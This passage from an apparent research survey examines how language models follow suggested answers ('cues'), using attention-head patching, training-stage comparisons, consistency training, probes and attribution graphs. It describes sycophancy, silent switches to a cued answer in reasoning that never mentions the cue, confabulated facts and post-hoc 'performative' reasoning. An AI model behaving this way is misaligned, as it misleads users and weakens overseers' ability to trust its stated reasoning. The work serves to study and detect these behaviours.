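All four studies measure the answer immediately after the prompt. Gupta and colleagues use the logits at the last prompt token, and Pandey measures the heads at that token. Sun and colleagues tell the model to return a single letter, and Chen and colleagues begin the model's reply with "I believe the answer is (" so that it only has to add the letter. These studies show that a cue can change an answer within one forward pass, in some models through a small set of heads. None of them patched the heads after a chain of thought, so whether the same heads decide the answer then is an open question.

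What Gupta and colleagues did measure is how often the model follows the cue once it has reasoned. In Tulu-3-8B, as described earlier, reasoning first reduced cue-following much more on arithmetic than on knowledge questions. That result pools two versions of the model from successive stages of training. The cue was "I think the answer is X", on questions that the model got right without it, both at once and after reasoning. The versions differ most on arithmetic:

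| Version of Tulu-3-8B | Questions | Immediate answer | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | Arithmetic | 79% | 19% |
| After reinforcement learning | Arithmetic | 90% | 1% |
| Before reinforcement learning | Knowledge | 88% | 63% |
| After reinforcement learning | Knowledge | 96% | 65% |

The second version follows the cue more than the first when it answers immediately, but it hardly follows the cue at all on arithmetic questions when it reasons before answering. Testing only immediate answers would therefore rank the two versions in the wrong order for someone who lets the model reason through arithmetic before it answers.

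The earlier suggestion that a worked calculation gives the correct option too large a lead for the cue to overcome has less support than one might expect. Gupta and colleagues found that a model's confidence in its plain answer predicts whether it will follow a cue, but only moderately well. When they raised confidence artificially, by adding a direction to the hidden states, cue-following didn't reliably fall. In 13 usable settings, the relation went one way in seven and the other way in six. These results don't rule out that explanation, because most of the shifts in confidence were probably much smaller than the one a finished calculation produces.

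Cue-following also does not fall smoothly as answers become easier to derive. Gupta and colleagues predicted that questions of intermediate derivability would have cue-following rates between those for arithmetic (18%) and knowledge questions (68%), both measured after reasoning in an earlier run. The observed rates were 4% and 12%, both lower than the arithmetic rate.

The knowledge questions are more interesting because the model wrote out its reasoning and still gave the cued answer about two times in three. That reasoning seems to have rarely mentioned the cue. A keyword search over 109 such texts from Tulu-3 and OLMo-2 models flagged two, but Gupta and colleagues read both and found that neither referred to the cue. Nine of the stored texts were cut off at 1,200 characters, and a keyword search can miss a paraphrase. These are silent switches of the kind that first raised this subject,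 and they occur in a model family whose heads researchers have already mapped. The figures don't show whether L17H24 or its neighbors selected B at the end, or whether the reasoning had already argued for B.

Patching could help decide between these. A researcher would take a text that the model wrote under the cue and cut it just before the sentence that states the answer. They would then place the same text after the plain prompt and record the heads' outputs at the point where the model is about to name a letter. Writing those outputs into the run with the cue removes the cue's effect on these heads at that point without changing the text. If the answer changes from B to C, the cue was still acting through the heads at the end of the reasoning. If the model answers B even under the plain prompt, the text was enough by itself to produce that answer.

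Even if the answer changed back to C, the heads could have been reading either the prompt or hidden states at the positions of the reasoning, which need their own patches. To separate the two, a researcher can give every prompt position after the cue the keys and values it has without the cue, and hide only the cue itself. The model can then still look up the options at the answer position, and any remaining effect of the cue must come through the reasoning. Blocking attention from the answer position to the cue's tokens would not be enough, because the option tokens may also hold the cue's influence, as they do in the persuasion study. Blocking the whole prompt would also hide the options from the model.

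## What training does to the heads that carry the cue

The heads in these studies mostly come from models already trained to act as assistants, and a popular explanation of cue-following is that this training causes it. People who rate a model's answers sometimes prefer agreement to accuracy, and training on their ratings can pass that preference on to the model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that optimizing for such ratings increases agreement if agreeing answers are overrepresented among the high-reward answers the model could already give. This explains how training could strengthen the behavior, but it doesn't show whether training also creates the heads.

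Developers train a model in stages. *Pretraining* on large amounts of text produces a *base model*, which only continues text. *Supervised fine-tuning* then trains it to imitate example conversations, and preference training makes it favor answers that raters liked. Some developers add reinforcement learning at the end. The makers of Tulu-3 and OLMo-2 published a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, after each stage. Gupta and colleagues compared these checkpoints on questions that the models answered without written reasoning.

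### Base models already follow cues

Earlier evidence conflicted on whether base models show sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that one 2023 study found it in pretrained models, while another test that year did not find it in OpenAI's base models.

The format of the prompt can produce this kind of disagreement. Assistants read conversations in which special markers show who is speaking. When Gupta and colleagues used these markers with six base models, four of them answered only 11% to 16% of the questions correctly, which left few correct answers for a cue to overturn. In plain text, the same models followed cues often. The table gives the share of switches to the cued option on questions that both versions of a model answered correctly without the cue:

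| Model | Plain text: base | Plain text: assistant | Chat format: base | Chat format: assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75% | 58% | 0% | 48% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 70% | 62% | 0% | 62% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 71% | 25% | 2% | 37% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 51% | 19% | 46% | 14% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 25% | 8% | 20% | 15% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 33% | 43% | 19% | 77% |

Assistant training reduced Llama's cue-following in plain text, but someone who tested the model only in chat format would conclude that the training had created it. The rates for base models are approximate, because the most likely answer letter often differed from the answer the model went on to write. Scoring the written answers instead gave changes in the same direction for all six models, but OLMo-2's increase was no longer statistically significant.

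*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) likewise found that base models often switched from right answers to wrong ones, and that they did so less after supervised fine-tuning in all three model families. But agreement with users on matters of opinion rose from the base model to the final one, so the popular explanation may hold for opinions but not for exam questions. Models also seem to start following suggested answers early in training. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites work in which this behavior appeared within the first few billion tokens of OLMo-2's pretraining.

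Gupta and colleagues tested whether assistant training had built cue-following into the heads themselves by copying weights from the base model into the assistant version. They copied the query and output weights of three reader heads and three writer heads, which they had found by patching. Tulu-3-8B after supervised fine-tuning gave the cued answer on 80% of a fixed set of questions before the swap, and on 81% to 82% with the base model's weights in these heads or in a whole attention layer. In Gemma-2-2B, the rate fell from 100% to between 95% and 99%.

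Copying Tulu's first twelve layers into the base model raised the base model's cue-following in chat format from 21% to 90%. All six heads are in later layers, so the tuning may have changed what reaches them. But the copied layers also raised the base model's accuracy without a cue from 3% to 72%, so much of the effect may come from its new ability to answer in chat format. The copied heads still took their inputs from the assistant's other layers, so that result shows only that the heads' copied weights don't account for the difference between the two models.

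Chen and colleagues patched individual heads in base models, which Gupta and colleagues did not do. In Llama-3.1-8B, seven of the ten strongest early heads, which carry the user's opinion, were the same before and after assistant training, as were nine of the ten late heads that retrieve an answer. The late heads had almost the same effect in both versions, but the early heads had more than twice the effect in the assistant. Chen and colleagues kept the wording of the opinion the same but used chat format only for the assistant, so the format could account for part of this increase.

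### Two hundred ordinary examples

A base model needs very little training to start following cues in chat format. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama-3.1-8B base model on 200 generic assistant examples, none of which contained a cue. The tuned model gave the cued answer on 86% to 94% of the test prompts, depending on which examples they drew. Tulu's supervised fine-tuning, which used 939,000 examples, produced a rate of 80%. Even 200 examples of code raised the rate to between 81% and 91%.

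These rates include questions that the models could not answer anyway, and the briefly tuned models knew fewer answers than Tulu did. Patching avoids this problem by using only answers that were correct without the cue. Resetting eight heads that the researchers had found in Meta's own assistant, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, reversed 54% to 73% of the switches in the models tuned on generic examples. Resetting random heads reversed at most 3%. The brief tuning had therefore made the model use largely the same heads, although nothing in the examples rewarded agreement.

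Ordinary conversation in the prompt has part of the same effect without any training. In the base model, a cue raised the probability of the cued option by 6 percentage points without added dialogue and by 14 points with eight generic dialogue turns before the question. The increase in the fine-tuned Tulu was 47 points. When the researchers kept the text of the turns but removed the user and assistant markers, the base model's increase was 4 points. On 41 prompts that the model answered correctly with either version, it switched its answer 19 times with the marked turns and never with the unmarked text. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and the 41 prompts contained only 11 different questions.

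The change inside the network can also be simple. Gupta and colleagues took prompts without a cue and averaged the difference between Tulu's hidden states and the base model's at the answer position. Adding that average, a single vector, to the base model at layer 12 raised its cue-following from 18% to 87%, while a random vector of similar size had no effect. Cue-following in chat format may therefore be a side effect of learning to answer as an assistant.

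### What the last stage changes

The final training stage for Tulu-3 and OLMo-2 is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the reward comes from checking the model's output rather than from people's preferences. Cues had a larger effect after this stage, although it seems an unlikely source of agreeableness. Gupta and colleagues compared the checkpoints before and after it in 13 tests across five models. The cue's effect on the probability of the cued option rose in 12 of the tests, by 0.9 to 11.6 percentage points, and 11 of these increases were significant after correction for multiple tests.

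The exception was Tulu-3-70B, where the effect did not change. Its reinforcement learning altered the weights 45 times less than the 8B model's did, so this result is weak evidence about large models. The effect also depends on the training recipe. It was 15 to 16 points smaller in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct than in the final Tulu-3-8B, though both started from the same base model.

To find out what had changed inside the network, the researchers swapped attention patterns (the weights $w_{ts}$) between the two checkpoints. They ran both checkpoints on the same prompt and recorded the patterns in the six layers directly below the first reader head. They then reran one checkpoint with the other's patterns in those layers and left all its other computations alone. If $E$ is the cue's effect, the share of the difference that the swap moves is

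$$M = \frac{E_{\text{swapped}} - E_{\text{own}}}{E_{\text{other}} - E_{\text{own}}}$$

Suppose a cue adds 20 points to the probability of B in the earlier checkpoint and 26 in the later one. If the earlier checkpoint reaches 24 points with the later one's attention patterns, $M$ is 4/6, or 67%. For suggested answers, $M$ in the two directions of the swap was 72% and 73% in Tulu-3-8B, and 61% and 62% in OLMo-2-7B. Without a cue, the models still answered correctly. Reinforcement learning thus seems to have strengthened the cue's effect mainly by changing where these layers attend. Swapping only the queries moved about half of the difference in both models.

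Swapping patterns in any six layers might disturb a network enough to change its answers, so the researchers also swapped random sets of layers as controls. They decided in advance that swapping the chosen six had to move more than twice as much of the difference as swapping the strongest control set that avoided both those six and the reader layers. The result in Tulu did not meet this requirement. Two of the random sets included layer 17, which contains the strong writer head L17H24, and swapping them moved 63% to 74% of the difference.

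The researchers then drew 20 new random sets for each model, this time also avoiding the writer layer, and every set moved less than 30%. They fixed this second test before running it, as they had the first, but they designed it after seeing the first one fail and used the same questions. This makes it weaker evidence that the change is confined to these layers than a success on the first test would have been.

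The failure still fits what patching had shown about L17H24. Swapping layer 17 alone accounted for 64% to 68% of the difference, and swapping it together with the six layers below it accounted for 88% to 89%. The shares from swapping them separately add up to far more than the combined share, which would be expected if the lower layers act largely by changing where layer 17 attends. The reader layers fit less well, because swapping only those moved Tulu's behavior away from the other checkpoint's.

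### Training a model to ignore the cue

If ordinary training leaves the heads in place, training aimed at cue-following might still remove them. *Consistency training* teaches a model to answer the same way with and without a cue. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, compared four methods on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, again with immediate answers:

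- **BCT** (bias-augmented consistency training) uses the model's own answer to the plain prompt as the target for the prompt with the cue.
- **ACT** (activation consistency training) pulls the hidden states under the cue toward those from the plain prompt.
- **AttCT** (attention consistency training) does the same for the attention patterns over the question.
- **RMCT** (rate-matching consistency training) uses reinforcement learning to make the cued letter about as frequent with the cue as without it.

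All four trained on 1,213 questions with a suggested answer placed before the question. The first two columns of figures show the share of correct answers to new questions that a wrong suggestion overturned. The researchers also reset seven reader and writer heads in Gemma and three in Llama. The last two columns show the share of the remaining cue-induced errors that this corrected, across six kinds of cue.

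| Training | Wrong cue followed, Gemma | Wrong cue followed, Llama | Errors corrected by patching, Gemma | Errors corrected by patching, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 56% | 82% | 65% |
| BCT | 12% | 35% | 84% | 60% |
| ACT | 24% | 24% | 84% | 68% |
| AttCT | 26% | 27% | 86% | 69% |
| RMCT | 9% | 4% | 91% | 81% |

Every method made the models follow the trained cue less often, but patching the heads still corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors. Patching random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. The heads therefore still carry cues to the answer after training. But most of the remaining errors came from kinds of cue not used in training, so training could have largely stopped the heads from carrying the trained cue without affecting the others. On the trained cue alone, patching corrected at least 72% of the errors, though Llama had only five such errors left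 after RMCT.

None of the methods taught the models to tell right suggestions from wrong ones. The researchers tested this on questions that a model answered wrongly without a cue, both before and after training. ACT reduced how often Llama followed correct suggestions from 66% to 18%, and wrong ones from 57% to 15%. The other methods also reduced the two rates about equally. This is unsurprising because a model can satisfy every one of these training objectives by ignoring the cue. When the researchers used the correct answers to choose BCT's targets, Gemma lost less of the benefit of correct cues but also resisted wrong ones less well. Ignoring both equally is reasonable if a cue carries no evidence, as the definition here requires, but it discards useful evidence when the suggestion comes from someone who is usually right.

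The effect of training also depended on where the cue appeared in the prompt. ACT reduced how often Llama followed wrong cues by 93% when the cue came before the question, as in training, but by only 7% when it came at the end of the prompt. BCT reduced it by 72% at the front, but made Llama more likely to follow a wrong cue at the end than before training. RMCT worked best on Llama in both positions, with reductions of 97% at the front and 62% at the end. Among cues that Llama had originally followed at similar rates, ACT still achieved a reduction of 82% for cues before the options and 17% for cues after them, so the gap isn't explained by the fact that cues after the options tend to be stronger.

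Token order may explain the results for ACT and AttCT. Both trained the network to process the question and options as if an earlier cue were absent, but a cue at the end comes after those tokens and cannot affect how they are processed. Token order is a weaker explanation for BCT's results, because BCT also trains on the answer. Placing BCT's training cues at all four positions made it work on cues at the end of the prompt in both models, but on Llama it roughly halved the benefit for cues at the front.

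### Weaker behavior with the heads still in place

A low rate of cue-following after training is therefore poor evidence that the direct route is gone. The model may still follow a different kind of cue, or the same cue in a different place. Pandey reports an indirect parallel in heads that distinguish wrong opinions from right ones but don't carry the cue. Llama-3.3-70B has the same base as Llama-3.1-70B but newer assistant training, and agreement with mistaken users fell from 39% in the older model to 3.5% in the newer one. In the older model, 57 of the 72 heads most active for wrong opinions were also among the most active for false statements, compared with 51 in the newer one.

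When Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the models from all four methods on ordinary instruction data, cue-following rose in every one. In Llama after RMCT, it rose from 4% to 19%. But the same data also raised the rate in the untreated Llama from 56% to 70%, much as generic examples had done in the base model. After subtracting that general increase, the researchers found no clear relapse on the trained cue for any method.

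They also ran one check with written reasoning, using RMCT in its developers' setup. The share of answers that switched to the cued option fell from 65% to about 36%, compared with about 14% in the developers' released results. This check measured only the answers, so the drop could have come from a weaker direct route or from less biased reasoning.

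## Hidden states before and during the written reasoning

Hidden states can provide information about how a cue reaches a model's answer that the answers alone can't. They may already contain an answer before the written reasoning begins, or keep a trace of the cue while the model writes about something else.

### An answer before the first word

If a professor's remark determines the answer before the model starts to reason, the reasoning may mostly justify that answer. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for such early answers in prompts without cues. They tested five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on four kinds of yes-or-no question. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and they used a linear probe on the hidden state at the final colon to predict the answer the model would give after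 reasoning.

To build the probe, they averaged the hidden states that came before a "yes" answer and those that came before a "no", and took the difference:

$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

The probe scores a new question by the cosine similarity between the question's hidden state and $w$. Cox and colleagues report the AUC, which is the chance that a random "yes" case scores higher than a random "no" case. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

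| The model judges whether | Probe AUC across five models | Average accuracy gain from reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| An action is socially acceptable | 0.993 to 0.998 | −0.2 points |
| A sentence contains an anachronism | 0.988 to 1.000 | 1.2 points |
| A sentence about sports is plausible | 0.808 to 0.961 | 9.4 points |
| A conclusion follows from a logic puzzle | 0.688 to 0.878 | 9.7 points |

The options appeared in random order, so the letter alone would not have helped, and the probe must have detected the content of the answer.

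The probe did worst on the logic puzzles, where reasoning helped most. Cox and colleagues infer that models work out those answers while they write. But the individual models don't fit this explanation well. Gemma 2 9B gained 24 points from reasoning on the puzzles, more than any other model, and had the highest AUC, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the lowest AUC. Gemma 2 2B got only 62% of the puzzles right with or without reasoning, so many of its answers may have been guesses, which a probe can't predict.

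An early answer that came from a cue could affect the final answer in two ways. The model could retrieve the early answer at the position where it gives its final answer (the direct route), or it could write an argument for the early answer and then follow that argument (the text route).

Cox and colleagues produced texts that resemble both. They took questions that a model had answered correctly and added a multiple of $w$ to the hidden state at every position after the prompt, pushing the model toward the wrong answer. This technique, called *steering*, always flipped more answers than equally long pushes in random directions at right angles to $w$. Strong random pushes flipped about half the answers, as expected if the model were guessing.

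Some steered models made up facts. One wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which supported its new answer that a sentence about Messi was plausible. Cox and colleagues call this *confabulation*, and it resembles the text route because the written reasoning leads to the wrong answer. They use *non-entailment* for cases where the premises were true but the conclusion did not follow from them. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then judged the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible. This resembles the direct route because the answer changed without a matching change in the written reasoning.

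Cox and colleagues use the non-entailment cases to argue that steering doesn't act only through the text. But they kept steering while the model wrote its answer, so the steering may simply have changed the answer word, as they acknowledge. Similarly, in the confabulated texts, a false premise about Messi may have produced the wrong answer, or the steering may have produced both the premise and the answer. Turning the steering off before the model states its answer would help distinguish these possibilities.

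In a random sample of 200 steered texts, GPT-5-mini classified 47 as confabulations and 40 as non-entailment. It put the largest group, 108 texts, in a third category, with false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow even from those. Many of the flips therefore came with generally poor reasoning. When GPT-5-mini classified the same texts again, it gave the same label 81.5% of the time.

A model can also favor an answer strongly before it writes and still give a different one because of the reasoning it writes. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with three dots, at most 20% of the answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when they replaced it with a misleading version, between 52% and 78% of the answers about anachronisms changed, although the probe had predicted nearly all of those answers in advance.

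These models were trained to follow instructions but not specifically to reason at length. Cox and colleagues also tested one reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B. The probe was much less accurate on three of the four tasks, and steering flipped hardly more answers than random pushes did. Even on anachronisms, where the probe's AUC exceeded 0.9, steering had little effect. The findings may therefore not apply to the reasoning models that developers most want to monitor.

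### When the answer forms

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, again without cues. They cut each chain of thought at many points and tried to predict the final answer in three ways. They applied a probe to the hidden states up to that point, made the model answer immediately, and had a separate language model read the text so far and report whether the reasoning had settled on an answer.

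On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers often matched the final answer from the start, long before the text revealed it. On GPQA-Diamond, which has harder questions, the probe, the forced answers and the model reading the text all began near chance and improved at similar rates. Boppana and colleagues measured how far the probe's rate of improvement differed from that of the model reading the text. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast between the two datasets was weaker for GPT-OSS, with average differences of 0.435 and 0.227.

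In 215 of 522 MMLU texts from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence in the final answer was at least 90% at the beginning and never fell below that. In one of these texts, about the term "New World Order", DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative. In another text, about a line of Python code, the probe first predicted the answer for Python 2 and switched at about the point where DeepSeek-R1 wrote that the question was about Python 3.

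Steps in which the model backtracks, reconsiders or has a sudden realization made up 2.0% of the steps in the confident texts and 4.5% in the other texts. Boppana and colleagues take this as a sign that such steps reflect real uncertainty. That is probably true of many of them, but the model also wrote some when the probe detected no uncertainty. The timing was also inconsistent, as DeepSeek-R1's reconsiderations tended to follow shifts in the probe's prediction on MMLU but not on GPQA-Diamond.

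Paired tests of cues also often use MMLU and GPQA. If the pattern holds with a cue in the prompt, a cue on an MMLU question must often displace an answer that a large model favors from the start. On a GPQA question, the answer would stay open for longer, giving the cue more opportunity to influence it through the text. In smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy stayed flat for much of the text and rose only late, even on MMLU. The model in *Thought Branches*, whose reasoning gradually built toward the cued answer, belongs to this group.

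In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) used probes to predict whether a model would switch to the cued option. They tested Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B with three cues: an expert's opinion, an answer already given in the model's name, and a metadata tag. They kept only reasoning in which a keyword filter found no mention of the cue. Using the hidden state just before the first word of reasoning, the probes achieved an AUC between 0.65 and 0.82.

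Something in the hidden state before the reasoning is related to the later switch, but it may be the model's uncertainty about its own answer rather than a decision to follow the cue. An unsure model is easier to sway, so a probe that detected only uncertainty could predict some of the switches, even if the cue affected the answer only later, through the text. A probe on the plain prompt, which contains no cue, would help test this. If it predicted the switches equally well, the early signal would have little to do with the cue.

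### Traces of the cue while the model writes

The *logit lens* is a way of checking whether the cue is still present in the network later on. It converts an activation from an earlier layer into vocabulary scores, as the network normally does only after the last layer. Zaman and Srivastava used it on the output of the attention part of each layer:

$$\text{scores}^{(l)} = U \cdot \text{LayerNorm}\bigl(z^{(l)}\bigr)$$

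Here $z^{(l)}$ is the attention output of layer $l$ at one position, LayerNorm rescales it to a standard size, and $U$ contains a scoring vector for each token. If "Stanford" gets one of the highest scores while the model is writing about fossils, attention has probably brought in information from the professor's sentence.

Zaman and Srivastava found cue words among the top five tokens at some positions in reasoning that contained none of these words. Some of these positions were in phrases that sum up earlier points, such as "considering these". In Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, the scores for the cue words peaked twice between layers 20 and 25 on nearly all the question sets and at nearly every type of position.

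These traces are evidence that the network processes the cue while writing text that doesn't mention it, but they don't show how much the cue matters. "Stanford" and "professor" identify who gave the opinion but not which option that person chose. Because of the rescaling, an attention output that barely changes the hidden state produces the same ranking as one a hundred times larger. Later layers may also leave the information unused or cancel it out. Zaman and Srivastava accept that the logit lens can't establish a causal effect, so they also measured direct and indirect effects.

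Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes to identify the cued option itself. With an expert's opinion as the cue, a probe at layer 20 of Qwen-3-8B identified the option in 99% of MMLU cases at the start of the reasoning. Accuracy fell almost to the chance level of 25% in the middle and rose to 95% near the end. Across all the cues and question sets, accuracy at the end was above 86% for Qwen and Gemma, and lower but still well above chance for Llama.

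Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the cue as it approaches its answer. That would fit the direct route, or a model that copies the cued letter into the last sentence of its reasoning. The hidden states in the middle of the reasoning may still carry the cue despite the low probe accuracy there, because the probes used one hidden state at a time and the information may be at other positions. Boppana and colleagues found that linear probes on single states predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answer at near-chance levels, while probes that combined states from many positions with learned weights succeeded. Nobody has reported a similar probe for the cued option, so the hidden-state route remains possible even where single states appear to contain no information about the cue.

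The probes also identified the cued option accurately when the model did not choose it, so the model does not necessarily use information that a probe can decode. The cue remains in the prompt, where attention can bring it into a hidden state at any time, and a probe can find it there whether or not it affects the answer.

At the end of the reasoning, Mirtaheri and Belkin's probes could also distinguish answers that switched to the cued option from answers that would have been the same without the cue, and did so better than GPT-5-nano, which read the prompt, the reasoning and the answer. However, the cue pointed to every option in turn. When the answer was the same with and without the cue, the cue had named the option the model already preferred, which was often the correct one. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting whether the model considered the cued option correct, without detecting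 the cue's influence.

A probe can predict a model's behavior from its hidden states even when steering along the probe's direction doesn't change that behavior. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) inserted an error into a correct chain of thought and had Gemma-2-9B continue from there. The model either ignored the error, corrected it or followed it to a wrong answer. Probes on the hidden states around the error predicted with 75% accuracy which of these would happen. But steering the model along a probe's direction did not change the outcome at any layer or strength, across 11,556 continuations. Steering along eight directions changed the outcome in about a quarter of the cases where the model had followed the error.

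A probe's accuracy also depends on the labels it learns from. The same kind of probe, trained on the same hidden states but with labels from an earlier keyword rule, had reached 99.9%. Those labels partly reflected which type of error the researchers had inserted, and the probe could detect that instead of the model's response. Failed steering is also hard to interpret, because the network might use the information in a form that adding a vector can't change.

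### Replacing the states of the reasoning

Activation patching can test whether the states at the reasoning positions affect the answer. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, turned this idea into a score. They ran a model on a prompt that contained reasoning text and on one that did not. At one layer, they replaced the hidden states at the positions of the text with states from the run without it, and measured the drop in the log-probability of a reference answer $y$:

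$$\Delta_{\text{text}} = \max\bigl(0,\; \log P(y) - \log P_{\text{patched}}(y)\bigr)$$

They measured $\Delta_{\text{control}}$ in the same way, after patching an equal number of random positions outside the text. The *CoT Mediation Index* (CMI) of that layer is

$$\text{CMI} = \frac{\max(0,\; \Delta_{\text{text}} - \Delta_{\text{control}})}{\Delta_{\text{text}} + \Delta_{\text{control}}}$$

The "bypass" score is 1 − CMI. To limit noise, the CMI is set to zero if the two drops sum to less than 0.0001, and the denominator is kept at 0.001 or above.

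Suppose that patching the text lowers the answer's log-probability by 0.6 and patching random positions lowers it by 0.2. The CMI is then 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. If the drops are only 0.006 and 0.002, the CMI is still 0.5, although patching the text changes the answer's probability by less than 1%. If both drops are 3, the CMI is zero, even though the states of the text matter a great deal. The CMI therefore measures the relative size of the two drops, not how strongly the answer depends on the text.

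The table shows the average over all layers for eight of the eleven models, on questions from StrategyQA:

| Model | Mean CMI | Layers with a positive score, average per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-mini-MoE-instruct | 0.1230 | 27.03% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 0.0820 | 12.66% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0555 | 8.21% |
| phi-2 | 0.0107 | 2.66% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0107 | 2.66% |
| phi-4 | 0.0065 | 0.75% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0014 | 0.14% |
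| Qwen3-4B | 0.0000 | 0.00% |

Sathyanarayanan and colleagues themselves warn that a low CMI need not mean that a model almost completely bypasses the reasoning, which is what these figures would imply for most of the models if taken literally. Suppose an attention head in layer 12 carries the conclusion of the reasoning to the answer position. Replacing the states of the reasoning at layer 20 then has no effect, because the answer position already contains the conclusion. The CMI at layer 20 is zero and the bypass score is 1, even though the answer came from the written reasoning. Averaging over all layers includes many such zeros. Replacing the states at every layer at once would be a better test of whether the answer depends on them.

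The averages also come from only the first 20 questions in a file. The rows for phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B are identical in every column of the original table, including the layer count of 32. Qwen3-0.6B has 28 layers, so its row is probably a copying error.

The models didn't write the "reasoning" in this test either. For StrategyQA, it consisted of facts and other supporting material from the dataset, followed by "Let's think step by step." For ten questions from TruthfulQA, a collection built around common misconceptions, it was only that sentence. Those prompts contained no reasoning to bypass, yet Sathyanarayanan and colleagues report almost total bypass on them. On 20 math problems with worked solutions, the scores for DialoGPT-large, an older chatbot, ranged from 0 to 0.868.

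The choice of replacement states is also a problem. The researchers matched positions by their number in the prompt, and in the prompt without reasoning, "Final answer" and the answer itself come directly after the question. By this description, some of the states they inserted into the reasoning already contained the reference answer, which would make the drop smaller and the bypass score higher.

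None of the prompts contained a cue, so the scores can't show how a cue reaches the answer. Adding cues alone wouldn't separate the routes, because only one of the two prompts contains reasoning.

### Right answers from wrong chains

A different kind of patching suggests that hidden states can contain more information than the words at their positions. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, ran Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B twice on each of 1,319 grade-school math problems from GSM8K, once with step-by-step reasoning and once with a prompt that required an immediate answer. They then replaced the last hidden state of the immediate-answer prompt with the hidden state of a single reasoning token from the same layer, and let the model continue.

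Llama solved 84.6% of the problems with reasoning and 8.7% without it. For 99.5% of the problems, at least one patch produced the right answer. The exceptions were six problems that Llama had also got wrong with reasoning. For the roughly 200 other problems it had got wrong with reasoning, some hidden state from the failed reasoning led to the right answer.

The evidence that the network had found solutions that its text then missed is weaker than it sounds. Mehrafarin and colleagues tried every token of the reasoning at about half the layers, which comes to nearly 3,000 patches for a typical problem, so one success is easy to get. Successful patches were also much sparser when the original reasoning had failed. As a control, the researchers replaced the states behind successful patches with random vectors of the same length, and 20.7% of those patches still gave the right answer. Some of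 the effect therefore comes from disturbing the model, regardless of what the inserted state contains.

Many of the successful patches also made the model reason in writing again. When the patched model wrote out full reasoning, it reached the right answer 62.5% of the time, compared with 10.8% when it gave only a short answer. States from the first quarter of the reasoning worked best, and those from the best single location there led to right answers on 80% of the problems when the model had enough room to write. The model has calculated little by that point, so these states may mainly carry the instruction to work step by step. If so, the patched model would be attempting the problem again, and a new attempt sometimes succeeds after the first one fails.

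New attempts don't seem to explain all the results. For 92.7% of the problems, at least one patch made Llama give the right number with almost no other text. Problems that Llama had already solved by reasoning can account for at most 84.6%, so in some cases a state from failed reasoning appears to have supplied the answer directly. With so many patches per problem, a few of these could still be lucky guesses.

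A follow-up by Mehrafarin and Konstas, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, extended the method to 25 tasks. For each question, they averaged the states whose patches had given the right answer and subtracted half the average of the states whose patches had failed. They then rotated the last hidden state of the direct prompt to point in the resulting direction. Llama's average accuracy rose from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% for ordinary reasoning, and it wrote only 19 tokens per question. With the rotation, Llama correctly answered 64% of the questions it had got wrong both with and without reasoning, and Qwen correctly answered 70% of the questions it had got wrong both ways.

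However, the researchers needed the right answer to build each direction, because it determined which states counted as successes. The direction could therefore contain information about the answer that the model would not have found by itself. Rotating toward the average of the failed states lowered Llama's accuracy from its usual 46% to 9%, so the choice of states can push the model toward right or wrong answers. A single direction averaged over a task's questions gave no improvement. One missing control is to build a direction from the states that produce a particular wrong answer and measure how often the model then gives that answer. If this worked as well as rotating toward the right answer, the original result would be little evidence that the states favor the truth.

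Mehrafarin and colleagues used no cues, but similar patching could test the hidden-state route. The prompt would contain no cue and the words of the reasoning would stay the same, but the hidden states at those words would come from a run with the cue.

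## Attribution graphs of a model working backward from a suggested answer

Patching tests activations that a researcher has already picked out, whereas an *attribution graph* traces a single token the model wrote back to the internal features that contributed to it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. In one example, the cue is a number the user claims to have worked out by hand, and the model uses it to make up a step of its reasoning.

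### How researchers build a graph

Single neurons in a language model usually respond to many unrelated things, so a map of neurons would be hard to read. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a stand-in for part of the network. It replaces the part of each layer that processes each token position separately. The stand-in is made of units called *features*, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as the number 5 or the state of Texas. The stand-in for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.

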